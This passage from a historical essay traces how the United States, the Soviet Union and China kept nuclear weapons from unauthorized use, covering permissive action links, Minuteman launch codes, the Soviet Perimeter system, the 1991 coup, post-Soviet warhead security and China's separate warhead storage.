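- It could prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat.
- It could make a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that had seized it by force.

He thought existing safeguards already met the first purpose in part. The third purpose covered American officers as well as foreigners, and he thought the available equipment would "certainly deter" troops from using weapons without permission. The fourth was out of reach until engineers could make a weapon destroy itself when somebody tried to bypass the lock.

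Wiesner replied to the Joint Chiefs that the loss of readiness depended on who had the code. Either a headquarters far from the front or the American custodian beside the weapon could hold it. In a crisis, the government could release the code to the custodians and restore the readiness it had without the locks. He also thought the equipment was too simple to make the weapons less reliable. This was a good reply, but it also meant that a government could install the locks everywhere and gain no control if it gave the codes to the people it wanted to restrain.

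He offered Kennedy five programmes. The smallest covered the Jupiters and the bombs on allied aircraft kept on quick alert, usually four aircraft per squadron. It would cost about $3 million and finish in June 1963. The largest covered every weapon dispersed to NATO for American and allied forces, including those in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters. It would cost about $23 million and finish in August 1964.

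Kennedy chose the largest option. The archive's notes suggest that he may have rejected the smallest because it seemed unfair to the allies, which may help explain why American forces in Europe got locks too. *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) records officials explaining that May that a ban on putting the more powerful two-stage weapons on alert aircraft applied to American as well as allied planes. The members of Congress on the committee thought it was a bad idea to restrict the American planes.

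The order did not cover the missiles and bombers based in the United States. Wiesner's list included naval aircraft but not Polaris missile submarines, although officials had just told Congress that they would commit the submarines to NATO. The order did cover the Davy Crockett, an infantry gun that fired a nuclear warhead with the force of ten to twenty tons of TNT. Department officials had thought that they could fit it with a PAL, but according to the OpEdNews reprint, the locks proved too heavy.

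### What a PAL does

The first generation of PALs kept a weapon from being armed in two ways. Longer-range missiles and most aircraft bombs were to have the electromechanical switch. Bombs that could not easily take it, along with short-range missiles and artillery shells, got a cheaper substitute. On these bombs, a mechanical combination lock covered the socket for an arming plug, which the weapon needed to work. Custodians kept the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents.

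Soldiers could control access to a weapon's arming plug without a code. According to the Department of Defense history, state National Guard units manned more than half the air-defence batteries in the continental United States in January 1969, but Guardsmen could not legally have custody of the nuclear warheads on their Nike Hercules missiles. A separate detachment at each site therefore controlled access to the arming plug. The Soviets also divided control of weapons between two organisations, but the Americans did so to comply with custody rules, not because they feared the Guard.

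The combination locks gave the government some hours to recover a weapon, and Wiesner regarded them as a stopgap. He wanted every future weapon to have an electronic lock built into its circuitry, and he wanted research on weapons that would disable themselves if anyone tampered with them. Later PALs went broadly in this direction and were meant to leave a thief with nothing usable. Some encrypt the settings that the weapon needs to detonate properly, so bypassing the switch doesn't help a thief who lacks the code. Others come with devices that wreck the weapon, without a nuclear explosion, once someone defeats its other protections. doc.surf's *Permissive action link*, a copy of an encyclopaedia article, describes both features. Later designs also had longer codes and allowed only a few wrong attempts.

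### How the locks spread

Wiesner estimated that the programme Kennedy chose would cost $23 million and take until August 1964. At the May briefing Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the AEC, had expected the Jupiters alone to take until the end of 1962 or the following autumn. The bombs and the newer missiles would come after them. A popular version of the story has the work finished much sooner. Commonplace Facts (2020), for example, gives the same cost but says Kennedy's order was completed by September 1962.

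Later documents also rule out September. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, an online collection on nuclear command, includes an order of 22 March 1963 assigning "highest national priority" to the project for permissive links in NATO. Officials would hardly have given that priority to work they had finished six months earlier. In July 1964 the deputy secretary of defense was still writing to Bundy about a modified installation of PALs on various weapons. These documents don't show when the work in Europe ended. Today I Found Out's *For Nearly Two Decades the Nuclear Launch Code at all Minuteman Silos* reports that half the missiles in Europe still had simple mechanical locks twenty years after Kennedy's order. That is plausible for a stopgap, but the article also says there were 50 Minuteman missiles, when the United States had 1,000, so its figures need confirmation.

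The table gives the main dates for each force.

| Force | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| American and allied weapons assigned to NATO in Europe | Kennedy's order, 6 June 1962 | Completion planned for August 1964; highest national priority from March 1963; installation still under discussion in July 1964 |
| Bombers based in the United States | Outside the 1962 order | Coded locks probably in the 1970s |
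| Minuteman missiles | Decision postponed, August 1963 | Coded panel in launch centres by 1973 at the latest; codes sent from outside only from 1977 |
| Ballistic-missile submarines | Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review, 1994 | Coded controls due by 1997 |

The entry for bombers is the least certain. The entry for submarines is a target date, and the European programme shows that a target date can't be assumed to be the completion date. The controls on Minuteman and submarines are also not PALs in the strict sense, because they lock the launching system instead of the warhead. They would not protect a stolen warhead, but theft was a smaller worry for a missile in a silo or at sea than for a bomb on an allied airfield.

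The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on the silo missiles until engineers reported whether such a link was feasible. The familiar claim that Kennedy ordered PALs on the Minutemen therefore conflates two separate decisions.

### The eight zeros

The best-known story about American nuclear codes also concerns Minuteman. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a researcher on nuclear command, said that the code for unlocking the missiles had been 00000000 and that every crew knew it. *Launch Codes for Dummies* (2004), a short item published that June, repeated the claim. After more press coverage in 2013, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Air Force whether it was true. The Air Force replied that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch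 Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own manuals. The missiles would not accept a launch command until the crew had enabled them through a panel with eight small wheels for entering digits. In the 1973 manual, the wheels are set to eight zeros "under normal conditions", and a picture shows them in that position. To enable the missiles in war, the crew turned a switch beside the wheels, and the checklist had no step for entering a different number. The 1978 manual has a step for inserting an unlock code before turning the switch. Blair found no earlier mention of unlock codes in a series of manuals going back to 1962.

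His evidence has limits. He served from 1972 to 1974, according to the National Park Service, so he saw the procedure himself for only about two of the fifteen disputed years. The earlier manual is also for Minuteman II and the later one for Minuteman III, so part of the change might reflect the equipment.

The Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which Blair quotes, removes most of this doubt. To save money, the command wanted to employ fewer crews. Each crew would be on duty more often, so the command planned to let one member sleep during a shift. That would have left a single officer awake with the means of launching. According to the history, the command therefore had to eliminate the launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from the centre. From then on, the code would arrive only in the message ordering a launch.

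Whatever the digits were, the code was inside the launch centre until 1977. The Air Force's denial might be literally true. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the launch equipment, and the zeros may have been the wheel setting that released the code rather than the code itself. Either way, a crew could enable its missiles without hearing from anyone. The safeguards against an unauthorized launch were the need for two officers to cooperate and whatever checks other crews provided. Blair adds that crew members had long been sleeping on duty in violation of the two-person rule, so the two-officer safeguard was weaker than it looked.

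The control tightened in 1977 because the Air Force wanted to relax another control and cut costs. The command cited neither a coup scare nor a new Soviet threat in its explanation. Today the National Security Agency and the Strategic Command supply the codes needed to enable and launch a Minuteman, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*.

### Soviet blocking devices

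The evidence on Soviet locks is much thinner. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives the clearest sequence. At first the Soviet Union relied on separate storage, under the weapons industry until 1958 and then under the Defence Ministry's 12th Main Directorate. An order to release weapons came with codes, which the receiving unit checked against codes the General Staff had distributed in advance. These codes could prove that an order was genuine, but they could not physically stop a crew with a warhead from using it without an order. Podvig writes that early Soviet weapons had no blocking devices resembling PALs and that these came "much later", but he gives no date.

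If the codes that R-12 and R-14 missile crews in Cuba needed from Moscow in 1962 were of this kind, they authenticated an order and did not unlock anything. The real barrier to unauthorized use would then have been that the warheads were kept away from the missiles.

In the second half of the 1960s that barrier disappeared for part of the force. Once the Soviet Union had missiles in silos, the specialists installed the warhead and handed the armed missile over to its crew. Launch orders still went out over the general-purpose military communications system, and Podvig notes that Soviet planners gave little attention to command procedures in that decade. A Soviet silo crew around 1968 may therefore have been in much the same position as an American one, with an armed missile and no code to keep the crew from firing it. Without a date for the blocking devices, we cannot confirm this, but we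 also cannot confidently claim that Moscow had tighter control over its missiles than Washington did in those years.

The Soviet Union then built a more elaborate system. According to a 2002 interview with Gennady Khromov, a former participant, which Podvig cites, its designers aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. In the finished system, launch equipment physically could not carry out an order in peacetime. The leadership first had to send a "preliminary command", which connected the channels that an order would travel through. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, adds that the launch order itself carried release codes for the missiles.

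If the chapter is right, some of these safeguards also restrained the ruler, whereas most negative control does not try to hinder orders from the legitimate authority. The system would not transmit a launch order unless the early-warning network had signalled an attack. For a first strike, with no attack to detect, the supreme commander and the defence minister both had to order the signal produced by hand. An American president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement.

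According to the chapter's notes, there is "almost no information" about the system in public, and the most complete description is a 1995 book by Blair. He is therefore a principal source on both countries' controls. The rest comes largely from Valery Yarynich, who wrote about Soviet command from inside knowledge, and a few articles. Podvig relies mostly on semi-official histories, memoirs and interviews. No known Soviet document shows who wanted blocking devices, who resisted them and when they arrived, as NSAM 160 does for the United States.

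### Late compared with what

According to Podvig, the United States was developing and ordering blocking devices while Soviet weapons still had none. The Soviet Union had less need of them because it kept most warheads in depots until the silo missiles arrived. That reduced its readiness, and American governments were not prepared to accept the same loss. They found PALs attractive because they expected them to provide control without moving the weapons back.

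How far the locks lagged behind the available technology varied by force. For the weapons in Europe the delay was short. Sandia had a working prototype in the spring of 1961, and Kennedy ordered the locks about fifteen months later, although Wiesner admitted that the equipment left something to be desired. A combination lock over a socket needed no new science, and the government could presumably have had one years earlier, but nobody in authority had asked for it. Minuteman is a clearer case of avoidable delay. Its launch centres had a panel built to take an eight-digit code for at least four years before the Strategic Air Command sent real codes from outside. The change required only a new panel and a decision to keep the code somewhere else, so engineering did not cause the delay.

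Relative to the risk, the locks came late nearly everywhere. By fiscal 1961 the AEC had custody of less than a tenth of the stockpile (Belk 1961, *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy*), so civilian guards no longer offered much protection. When Kennedy took office, about 500 warheads were in Europe for allied forces. His pause on sending more kept that number roughly steady for over a year, which was itself a form of negative control. But in the spring of 1962 the government decided to send about 1,000 more, and Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told Congress that they would go before the locks were ready. Officials feared that further delay would damage the alliance. At the same briefing they said they preferred not to publicise how they guarded the weapons on allied alert aircraft until permissive links had made American custody "more effective".

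Coded locks would not have removed every risk. Blair quotes a 1962 Minuteman checklist for a fault alarm in the launch equipment. After such an alarm, about half the conditions for a launch were in place, and one more error could start the countdown. The crew could prevent this for roughly two hours and forty minutes by recalibrating the missile. In some cases, he writes, a security team then parked a truck on the silo lid, hoping the truck would fall in and crush the missile if the lid opened.

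The order in which American weapons got locks doesn't fit well with the idea that regime type decides how tightly a country controls its weapons. Elected legislators forced the adoption of locks in Europe over the services' resistance, which supports Feaver's emphasis on Congress. But Congress and presidents left Minuteman and submarine crews able to launch without a code for much longer. The committee worried mainly about allies and the law. American leaders mostly accepted locks where they gave up little by doing so. Submarines probably got them last because they are the hardest force to reach by radio, so requiring a code from outside reduces their readiness the most.

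## 1974–1991: Soviet automatic retaliation and the coup against Gorbachev

Tight control over launch crews left the Soviet Union open to decapitation, because the crews depended on codes from the General Staff. In 1974 Soviet engineers began work on Perimeter, which was meant to get a launch order to the missiles even if an attack had killed the leaders. Perimeter was designed for an attack from abroad, but in August 1991 Gorbachev's own defence minister, the head of the KGB and other coup plotters cut him off from his nuclear weapons.

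### How Perimeter worked

On 13 November 1984 American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles, fired forty minutes apart, in what looked like a routine test. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described it as a rehearsal of Perimeter. He had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials had confirmed important details. In his account, the system works in four steps:

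1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a message from its war room to a radio station in a bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow. The message contains part of the unlock codes that the General Staff normally withholds from lower commanders.
2. The station can now act on its own. Its instruments register whether it has lost contact with the General Staff and whether nuclear weapons have exploded nearby.
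3. If so, the station assembles a launch order, complete with codes, and sends it through a buried antenna to special rockets as far as 600 miles away.
4. The rockets fire themselves and spend about thirty minutes flying over the missile fields, broadcasting the order. Missiles that receive it launch without any action by their crews.

In the 1984 rehearsal the order went from a mock war room in Leningrad to the radio station, and from there to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed it to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka.

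Experts disagree about what the people in the bunker were there to do. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was "totally automated", which would leave the team no decision to make. In ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a history of the system, said that Soviet planners had considered and rejected a fully computer-driven version. He calls that version Dead Hand, although many other writers use the name for Perimeter itself. In the system the Soviets built, he said, a leader who turned on the switch gave the decision "to somebody else". If he is right, the officers in the bunker could still choose not to retaliate. Yarynich, the insider on Soviet command, was closer to Hoffman. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, a blog post that quotes an article in *Wired*, reports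 his view that Perimeter was never meant to be a traditional doomsday machine.

Hoffman also says the political leader switches the system on, whereas Blair says the General Staff does. If Blair is right, the generals could have prepared the system for launch without the ruler, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Soviet leaders kept firm control of the weapons. Neither side's evidence settles the matter. Blair did not name his informants, and he was arguing for taking missiles off alert, so he had reason to stress the danger. Yarynich had served in the system he was defending.

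### Relaying an order and replacing one

Part of Perimeter only relays orders. If the General Staff has already decided to retaliate, Perimeter's rockets can transmit the order to missiles whose normal communication links the enemy has destroyed. This strengthens positive control without giving anybody new authority. It may also strengthen negative control, because a launch requires the cooperation of fewer officers. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) gives the need for fewer officers as one reason to expect automation to appeal to regimes that fear a coup.

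The radio station can also send a launch order that no leader gave. Whoever turns it on has approved retaliation in advance for a defined emergency. This is close to predelegation, a comparison Blair himself made. He wrote that until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders could order retaliation after losing contact with the national authorities and seeing signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He thought the American version had less gadgetry but spread the authority to launch more widely. Eisenhower's instructions were also always in force, while the Soviet station lacked the codes until the General Staff sent them. In Arceneaux's terms, Perimeter was a form of conditional control.

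Perimeter may have been meant to prevent hasty decisions. According to Hoffman, the aging Soviet leaders did not want to decide within minutes whether a radar signal was an attack or a flock of geese. A leader who knew that retaliation would follow his death could wait. Yarynich and another Soviet veteran, Zheleznyakov, said the system was there to restrain hotheads in Moscow who might otherwise launch too early. Soviet secrecy partly supports their account. Hoffman says the Americans knew nothing about Perimeter, so it could not have deterred them, though it could have reassured Soviet leaders. But a system that gives leaders more time also creates a new way for war to start by mistake, if someone has turned it on and its sensors or crew are wrong.

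Perimeter counts partly against the hypothesis about regime type, because it automated retaliation in an autocracy that feared decapitation. The Soviet Union built locks to stop its crews from launching and a machine that could open them, but it kept the machine's codes elsewhere in peacetime. Tight control in peacetime can therefore coexist with automation for war, and an observer who knew only the peacetime rules would have misjudged how much control Soviet leaders were willing to give up in an emergency.

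### The briefcase in Crimea

From 1983 the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each had a portable terminal called a Cheget, usually known as the nuclear briefcase. The World (2016) described the one carried for Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet president, as a black Samsonite case weighing 3.3 pounds. The colonels who looked after it sat in his anteroom, rode behind his car and slept wherever he slept. He could use it to raise the alert level and, after the early-warning network had reported an attack, to authorize a launch.

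In August 1991 Gorbachev was on holiday at Foros, in Crimea, shortly before he was due to sign a treaty giving the Soviet republics more power. Officials who wanted to stop the treaty formed an Emergency Committee. Its members included the vice-president, Gennady Yanaev, the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, and the chairman of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov.

The best evidence of what happened to the briefcase is the testimony that prosecutors took from its officers. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates parts of it. At 16:32 on 18 August the equipment in the officers' guesthouse, a hundred metres from Gorbachev's residence, lost its connections. General Valentin Varennikov, who commanded the Ground Forces and had joined the plot, told the watch commander, Kirillov, that this was how things should be, that it would last a day, and that the president knew about it.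 When Kirillov asked the head of the KGB's bodyguard directorate what was going on, the directorate head told him it was none of his business.

Colonel Viktor Boldyrev ran the unit in Moscow responsible for the briefcases. The next morning his duty officer told him that a rock slide near Foros had cut the cable. Boldyrev had already heard about the Emergency Committee on the radio and doubted this explanation. The briefcase officers had instructions to obey only the president, but the KGB controlled access to the compound and refused to let a new shift in. The General Staff then ordered the officers back to Moscow with the terminal. They flew there that evening, after somebody had erased the terminal's memory.

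In *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais 2013), the arms control specialist Nikolai Sokov reconstructed the coup and calculated that Gorbachev was without control for about 73 hours. Time magazine's contemporary report, *Where Was the Black Box?*, put the figure at 76 hours and said the plotters had held the release codes throughout. This account exaggerates the importance of the president's terminal, which was useless by the time it reached Moscow. Yazov and Mikhail Moiseev, the chief of the General Staff, had their own terminals.

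### Could the plotters have launched?

Accounts of those two terminals contradict each other. Boldyrev testified that disconnecting the president's terminal disabled the whole system for commanding the strategic forces. Yarynich wrote that operators in Moscow deactivated both remaining terminals, and Tsypkin accepts this. Sokov argues that the other two terminals gained the power to order a launch after a long silence from the president's, because the system had to survive the loss of a president. But Sokov also says that someone had to have raised the alert level beforehand, and there is no sign that Gorbachev had.

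Sokov's main evidence is that the plotters did raise the alert on the morning of 19 August. A submarine commander, Igor Kudrin, said twenty years later that all the Northern Fleet's strategic submarines had gone on alert. A navigator at an air base near Khabarovsk wrote that technicians loaded nuclear weapons onto his regiment's aircraft, for the first time he could remember, and gave the crews one envelope with arming codes and another with their target. An hour later the regiment returned to a lower level of readiness.

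These stories are alarming if true, but the second comes from a blog entry and neither proves that anyone used a briefcase. Yazov could presumably have raised the alert with an ordinary order. American eavesdroppers reportedly heard nothing unusual between the General Staff and the Strategic Rocket Forces, but that would not rule out an alert among submarines and aircraft. Yarynich and Sokov could both be right if the operators deactivated the terminals only after the president's terminal had left Crimea on the evening of 19 August.

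The commanders of the nuclear forces did not all support the coup. Air Force chief Yevgeni Shaposhnikov openly refused the committee's orders, and Sokov says an Air Force staff officer confirmed this to him at the time. Tsypkin reports that Shaposhnikov and the heads of the navy and the Strategic Rocket Forces agreed to block any commands from the plotters to the strategic forces. An account quoted on the blog Vukutu credits General Maksimov, the rocket forces' commander, with making the pact. The pact is plausible, but participants had good reason to say afterwards that they had resisted, so it is not established.

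Whether the plotters could have started a nuclear war depends on the kind of launch they wanted. According to Podvig's book, an unprovoked strike needed both the supreme commander and the defence minister. The plotters had the minister, and Yanaev claimed the presidency. But Tsypkin found no evidence that anyone gave Yanaev a briefcase, and only the military could have activated one for him. Tsypkin concludes that a single faction had practically no chance of seizing control of the strategic weapons. However, according to The Moscow Times, Valentin Stepankov, the chief prosecutor, decided that the top generals and the KGB had controlled the nuclear forces all along, and that the briefcase was not essential. Blair also believed that the military had all the codes it needed.

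Yuri Maslyukov, who headed the commission overseeing the defence industry, said the General Staff could, however, order retaliation without a president. Sokov thinks the plotters could have done so if the warning network had reported an attack. A false alarm was therefore probably a greater danger than a deliberate launch. For three days, the plotters who had detained Gorbachev would have had to judge whether such an alarm was real.

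The Soviet arrangements were best suited to stopping officers who acted against their superiors, but in August 1991 the superiors were among the plotters. By Sokov's count, the plotters needed the cooperation of only three men to take over: the KGB chairman, who controlled Gorbachev's guards and telephones, and the two officials with the other briefcases. Tsypkin blames politics rather than technology, because the briefcase officers and their commanders gave way to the KGB out of a fear that went back decades. The secret police, which Soviet leaders had used to watch the army, isolated Gorbachev while the army's chiefs went along. If the story of the commanders' pact is true, one of the remaining safeguards was the willingness of senior officers to disobey their minister. A system built to stop rogue officers is tested hardest when rulers turn on one another, because officers loyal to the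 chain of command no longer know whom to obey.

Senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about nuclear control on 2 September in Moscow and was not reassured, according to the National Security Archive (2021). That month Gorbachev's government stripped the KGB of responsibility for guarding the leaders. In December Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, set up a separate agency for government communications. The hypothesis about regime type predicts stronger controls after a coup attempt, but these measures protected leaders and their communications. As far as Sokov and Tsypkin could tell, the launch system itself did not change.

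### Warheads outside Russia

The coup made people in the West fear that the plotters might fire missiles, and that ethnic conflict might let somebody seize weapons in an outlying republic (Kramer 1991, *Warheads and Soviet Chaos*). The second fear already had some basis. In January 1990, nationalists in Azerbaijan reportedly tried to capture nuclear weapons near Baku. A participant told Sokov anonymously that a crowd had blocked the runway as bombers prepared to fly warheads out. He said the lead captain ordered a cannon fired into the concrete, with the shots moving towards the crowd until people ran.

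Details of the incident are sketchy, but Sokov believes it led Moscow to withdraw tactical (shorter-range, battlefield) weapons from nearly all the outer republics. By the spring of 1991 these weapons probably remained only in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Moscow sent most of the withdrawn warheads to better-protected central depots, so its arsenal was already safer when the plotters moved against Gorbachev.

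A CIA list from September 1991, published in the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016), shows 3,429 strategic warheads outside Russia, in addition to tactical warheads. In December the American defense secretary, Dick Cheney, assumed a total Soviet stockpile of 25,000 to 30,000 warheads and estimated that even if the Soviets kept 99 percent of them secure, they could lose control of as many as 250. He assumed the failure rate and had no evidence that any warheads had been lost. The CIA's analysts had judged the controls generally adequate unless there was something like a nationwide civil war.

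No credible evidence has emerged that any warhead went missing. The archive gives much of the credit to the Nunn-Lugar programme, which began with $400 million from the United States to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. But President George H. W. Bush signed it into law only in December 1991, after the coup and after Moscow had withdrawn its warheads from most of the republics. The programme can therefore explain the safe removal of weapons in later years better than their safety in 1990 and 1991. Sokov gives more credit to the people guarding the warheads, who mostly kept to their duties as the state collapsed.

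The most severe test of this was in Ukraine. Its president, Leonid Kravchuk, stopped the removal of tactical warheads in February 1992. The removal resumed under an agreement that let both sides check every warhead's serial number against Moscow's records, and it ended in May. During this period, officers of the strategic forces in Ukraine were swearing allegiance to the new state. Two units guarding warheads did the same in May, which gave Ukraine custody of nuclear weapons without the codes to arm them. Russian specialists thought Ukraine could gain operational control within nine months. Ukrainian military experts advised against trying, because the country would have needed an expensive industry to maintain the weapons. American pressure was another reason to give them up. The coded locks allowed time for these considerations to persuade Ukraine's leaders. The withdrawals from the three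 republics continued until 1996.

The claim that nothing was lost depends partly on a count that was ordered only in 1996. Alexander Lebed, a retired general who had briefly run Russia's Security Council, said in 1997 that his commission had found only 48 of 132 portable nuclear devices. The commission's head announced in 2004 that it had matched all the records to weapons. Sokov believes him, and thinks the gap arose because crews put warheads in the nearest depot without proper paperwork during hurried moves. Apparently nobody had tried to compare records with weapons before Lebed ordered it, so for about four years Moscow could not have proved that it still had them all.

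Controls on nuclear material fared worse. The American embassy in Moscow reported in 1994 that Soviet nuclear security had relied on secret police restrictions across society and on isolating the specialists, without the protection that American sites had. Once people could travel and trade, those restrictions no longer worked. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a worker at a plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, carried out about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium over five months. He took 50 to 70 grams at a time, which the accounting system treated as normal production loss, and kept the uranium in a jar on his balcony. The police found it by accident when they arrested three friends he had met at the railway station.

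## 1964–2026: China stores its warheads apart from its missiles

China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 and still stores most of its warheads apart from its missiles. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads and stores nearly all of them away from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. This makes China less ready to launch, so it is the best single case for the idea that autocracies will give up readiness for negative control. But the Soviet Union stopped storing warheads apart from many of its missiles once it had silos for those missiles, and China has built about 350 new silos in the past few years. American officials believe China wants to be able to launch before an enemy's warheads land.

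### The commission and its custodians

The Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands China's armed forces, has the final say over the warheads. Xi Jinping chairs it. The commission's power comes from the party's Central Committee and not from state law, so a legitimate order is one that comes from the party. In April 2026 the Chinese government reported to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that command of its nuclear forces was "highly centralized", that they normally stayed at a "moderate level of alert", and that the commission would order any increase. The report did not explain how the commission would decide to launch. Tertrais, in the collection he edited with Sokolski, expects a group of top party and military leaders to decide, but he calls the procedures unclear. Outsiders do not know whether Xi can decide alone, as an American president can.

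Much of what outsiders know about the warheads' custodians comes from Mark Stokes, an American defence attaché in Beijing in the early 1990s who later ran the Project 2049 Institute, a Washington think tank. In 2010 he published a study that located the central warhead store in the Qinling Mountains of Shaanxi province. He found it by reading Chinese-language publications from the army and other government bodies, according to *China's Central Nuke Storage ID'd* (Minnick, 2010). *China's Centralized Warhead Storage* (Lewis, 2010) quotes the study's main finding that in peacetime the organisation managing the warheads is separate from the missile bases and launch brigades. The same organisation apparently also manages any warheads meant for the air force and navy.

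The army long called this organisation 22 Base. Recent sources call it Base 67 and place its headquarters in the city of Baoji. It began in the 1960s under the National Defense Science and Technology Commission, a military body that oversaw the nuclear test sites. The missile force, then called the Second Artillery, had no control over warheads in peacetime. In 1979 the Central Military Commission moved 22 Base into the Second Artillery, which was renamed the Rocket Force in 2016.

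Since 1979, one service has held both the missiles and the warheads. The custodians still work in their own units, and Stokes found that the missile force reported directly to the commission, bypassing the general staff. But the custodians have closer ties to the launch crews than the Soviet 12th Main Directorate had to the missile troops. In 2010, for example, a colonel moved from a regional warhead depot to a missile brigade as its political commissar, the party's representative (Project 2049 Institute, *Bound to fail*, 2011). Keeping custodians in separate units protects well against a rogue brigade, but less well against a disloyal commander of the whole missile force, who also commands the custodians.

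### How a warhead reaches a missile

The central store is a tunnel complex in Taibai County, deep in the Qinling range. Stokes describes a battalion of perimeter guards, video and infrared surveillance, fingerprint checks and a computerised inventory. Each of the six regional missile bases has a smaller depot, where an "equipment inspection" unit stores and tests warheads. Stokes thought that each depot kept only a handful for long, and that a special regiment moved warheads between the depots and the central store.

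Kristensen and colleagues, drawing on earlier analysts, list six stages between peacetime and a launch:

1. Everyday readiness.
2. Missile bases speed up their launch preparations and tighten security.
3. The bases, with their air defences and ground crews, go to maximum readiness.
4. Designated base commanders receive authority to launch, which they may use only when a formal order arrives.
5. A preparatory order sets the timing. Mobile launchers enter their launch sites, and crews at silos begin pre-launch work.
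6. The Central Military Commission issues the formal order.

At some point in this sequence, the warheads have to leave storage. They travel by rail or road, and sometimes by air, from the central store to the regional bases and then to the brigades. For most brigades, the regional base probably mates the warhead to the missile, but at the three newest silo fields the brigade's own personnel probably do it on site. Stokes wrote that crews mated warheads only at raised alert and perhaps occasionally for training, but the stage at which they do so is not publicly known.

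Commanders who receive authority at the fourth stage must still wait for an order, unlike those under Eisenhower's predelegation. Once a warhead is on its missile, though, distance no longer prevents the crew from firing it. Only a code, a lock or the crew's discipline could, and very little is publicly known about Chinese codes and locks. In Arceneaux's terms, China has conditional control, with an unusually large difference between its peacetime and wartime arrangements.

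### The Cultural Revolution reaches the nuclear sites

In 1966 Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against supposed enemies within the party, and called on young radicals known as Red Guards to carry it out. China had first tested a nuclear weapon only two years earlier. The nuclear programme's main research and production site, the 221 Factory, was in the western province of Qinghai. The first warhead storage tunnel, finished in 1964, was also there, and 22 Base guarded both. In a chapter of Sokolski and Tertrais's collection, Stokes reconstructs what happened there.

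In September 1966 the factory's engineers split into factions. In January 1967 a radical group from a military institute in Harbin, led by Mao's nephew Mao Yuanxin, tried to occupy nuclear facilities by force. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of the weapons programme, had the group intercepted. In February Wang Enmao, who commanded the Xinjiang military region, threatened to take over the test base at Lop Nur unless Mao restrained the Red Guards.

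The worst violence came on 23 February 1967. Red Guards had taken over the provincial newspaper's building in Xining, Qinghai, and one of the factions from the 221 Factory had joined them. Zhao Yongfu, the army's deputy commander in the province, sent troops to retake the building, and they killed 169 civilians and injured 178. On 5 March Premier Zhou Enlai put the province under martial law and put the army in charge of the factory. Jia Qianrui, the general who had surveyed possible storage sites in 1958, headed the committee that oversaw martial law. By 17 June things were calm enough for China to test its first hydrogen bomb.

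These events are alarming, but they are weak evidence that anyone nearly lost control of a warhead. The killings happened at a newspaper office. Stokes reports no attempt to seize a stored weapon, and he describes his historical data as limited. Tertrais, writing in the same book, dates Wang's threat to seize the nuclear test site to about December 1966 and says only that Wang "is believed" to have made it indirectly. The two chapters disagree about the date, so the sources behind the story are probably thin. If Wang did make the threat, he was an army commander using a nuclear site to bargain with Mao, and keeping custody of warheads outside the regional commands would help against that.

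The most frequently cited case is a missile test in October 1966. The Second Artillery, only a few months old, fired a medium-range missile with a live 12-kiloton warhead over populated areas from Gansu province to western Xinjiang. The warhead detonated as planned. Stokes says the test appeared to some to be unauthorized. But Nie later called it "a somewhat risky assignment", which suggests that a superior ordered it. Nie was apparently under pressure from radicals at the time. The test is better evidence that the leadership took a reckless risk than that it lost control of the missile force.

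Soon after the killings in Xining, leaders in Beijing ordered preparations to move production and storage farther inland, and by 1969 Jia had begun moving the warhead store to Taibai County. Stokes offers several possible reasons but cannot choose between them. The 1958 survey had already marked Taibai as a candidate site. Taibai was also far from the unrest at the factory and farther from the Soviet border, and by 1969 Chinese leaders feared a Soviet strike on their nuclear sites. The hypothesis about regime type predicts that controls will tighten after domestic turmoil even if the foreign threat stays the same. In China the turmoil and the Soviet threat grew together, so the move does not show which of them mattered.

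Mao had reason to worry about his generals. On 18 October 1969 Lin Biao, the defence minister and Mao's chosen successor, put the army on higher alert, apparently without asking Mao, who was furious. The two men fell out, and Lin died in a plane crash in Mongolia two years after the alert. Stokes suggests that Mao may have feared a rival using the nuclear weapons as a source of political power. That is a reasonable guess, but Stokes cites no document in which Mao says so.

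### Why keep them apart?

The Cultural Revolution, which Stokes considers a partial cause of the Chinese system, can at most have entrenched it. By his own account, an independent organisation had managed the warheads since 1964, two years before the upheaval began. Later events are better evidence that the party distrusted the army. The commission waited until the chaos had subsided before it put the custodians under the missile force, and even then it kept them separate from the launch brigades.

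Separate storage also had a drawback that matters for the hypothesis. In a 1991 assessment that Stokes cites, the missile force's analysts complained that launch battalions had too little training on live warheads. Few engineers in the unit responsible for the warheads' reliability had hands-on experience inspecting one. An army that rarely handles its warheads cannot easily steal them, but it may also mishandle them in a war. General Nichols had made much the same point to the AEC in 1948.

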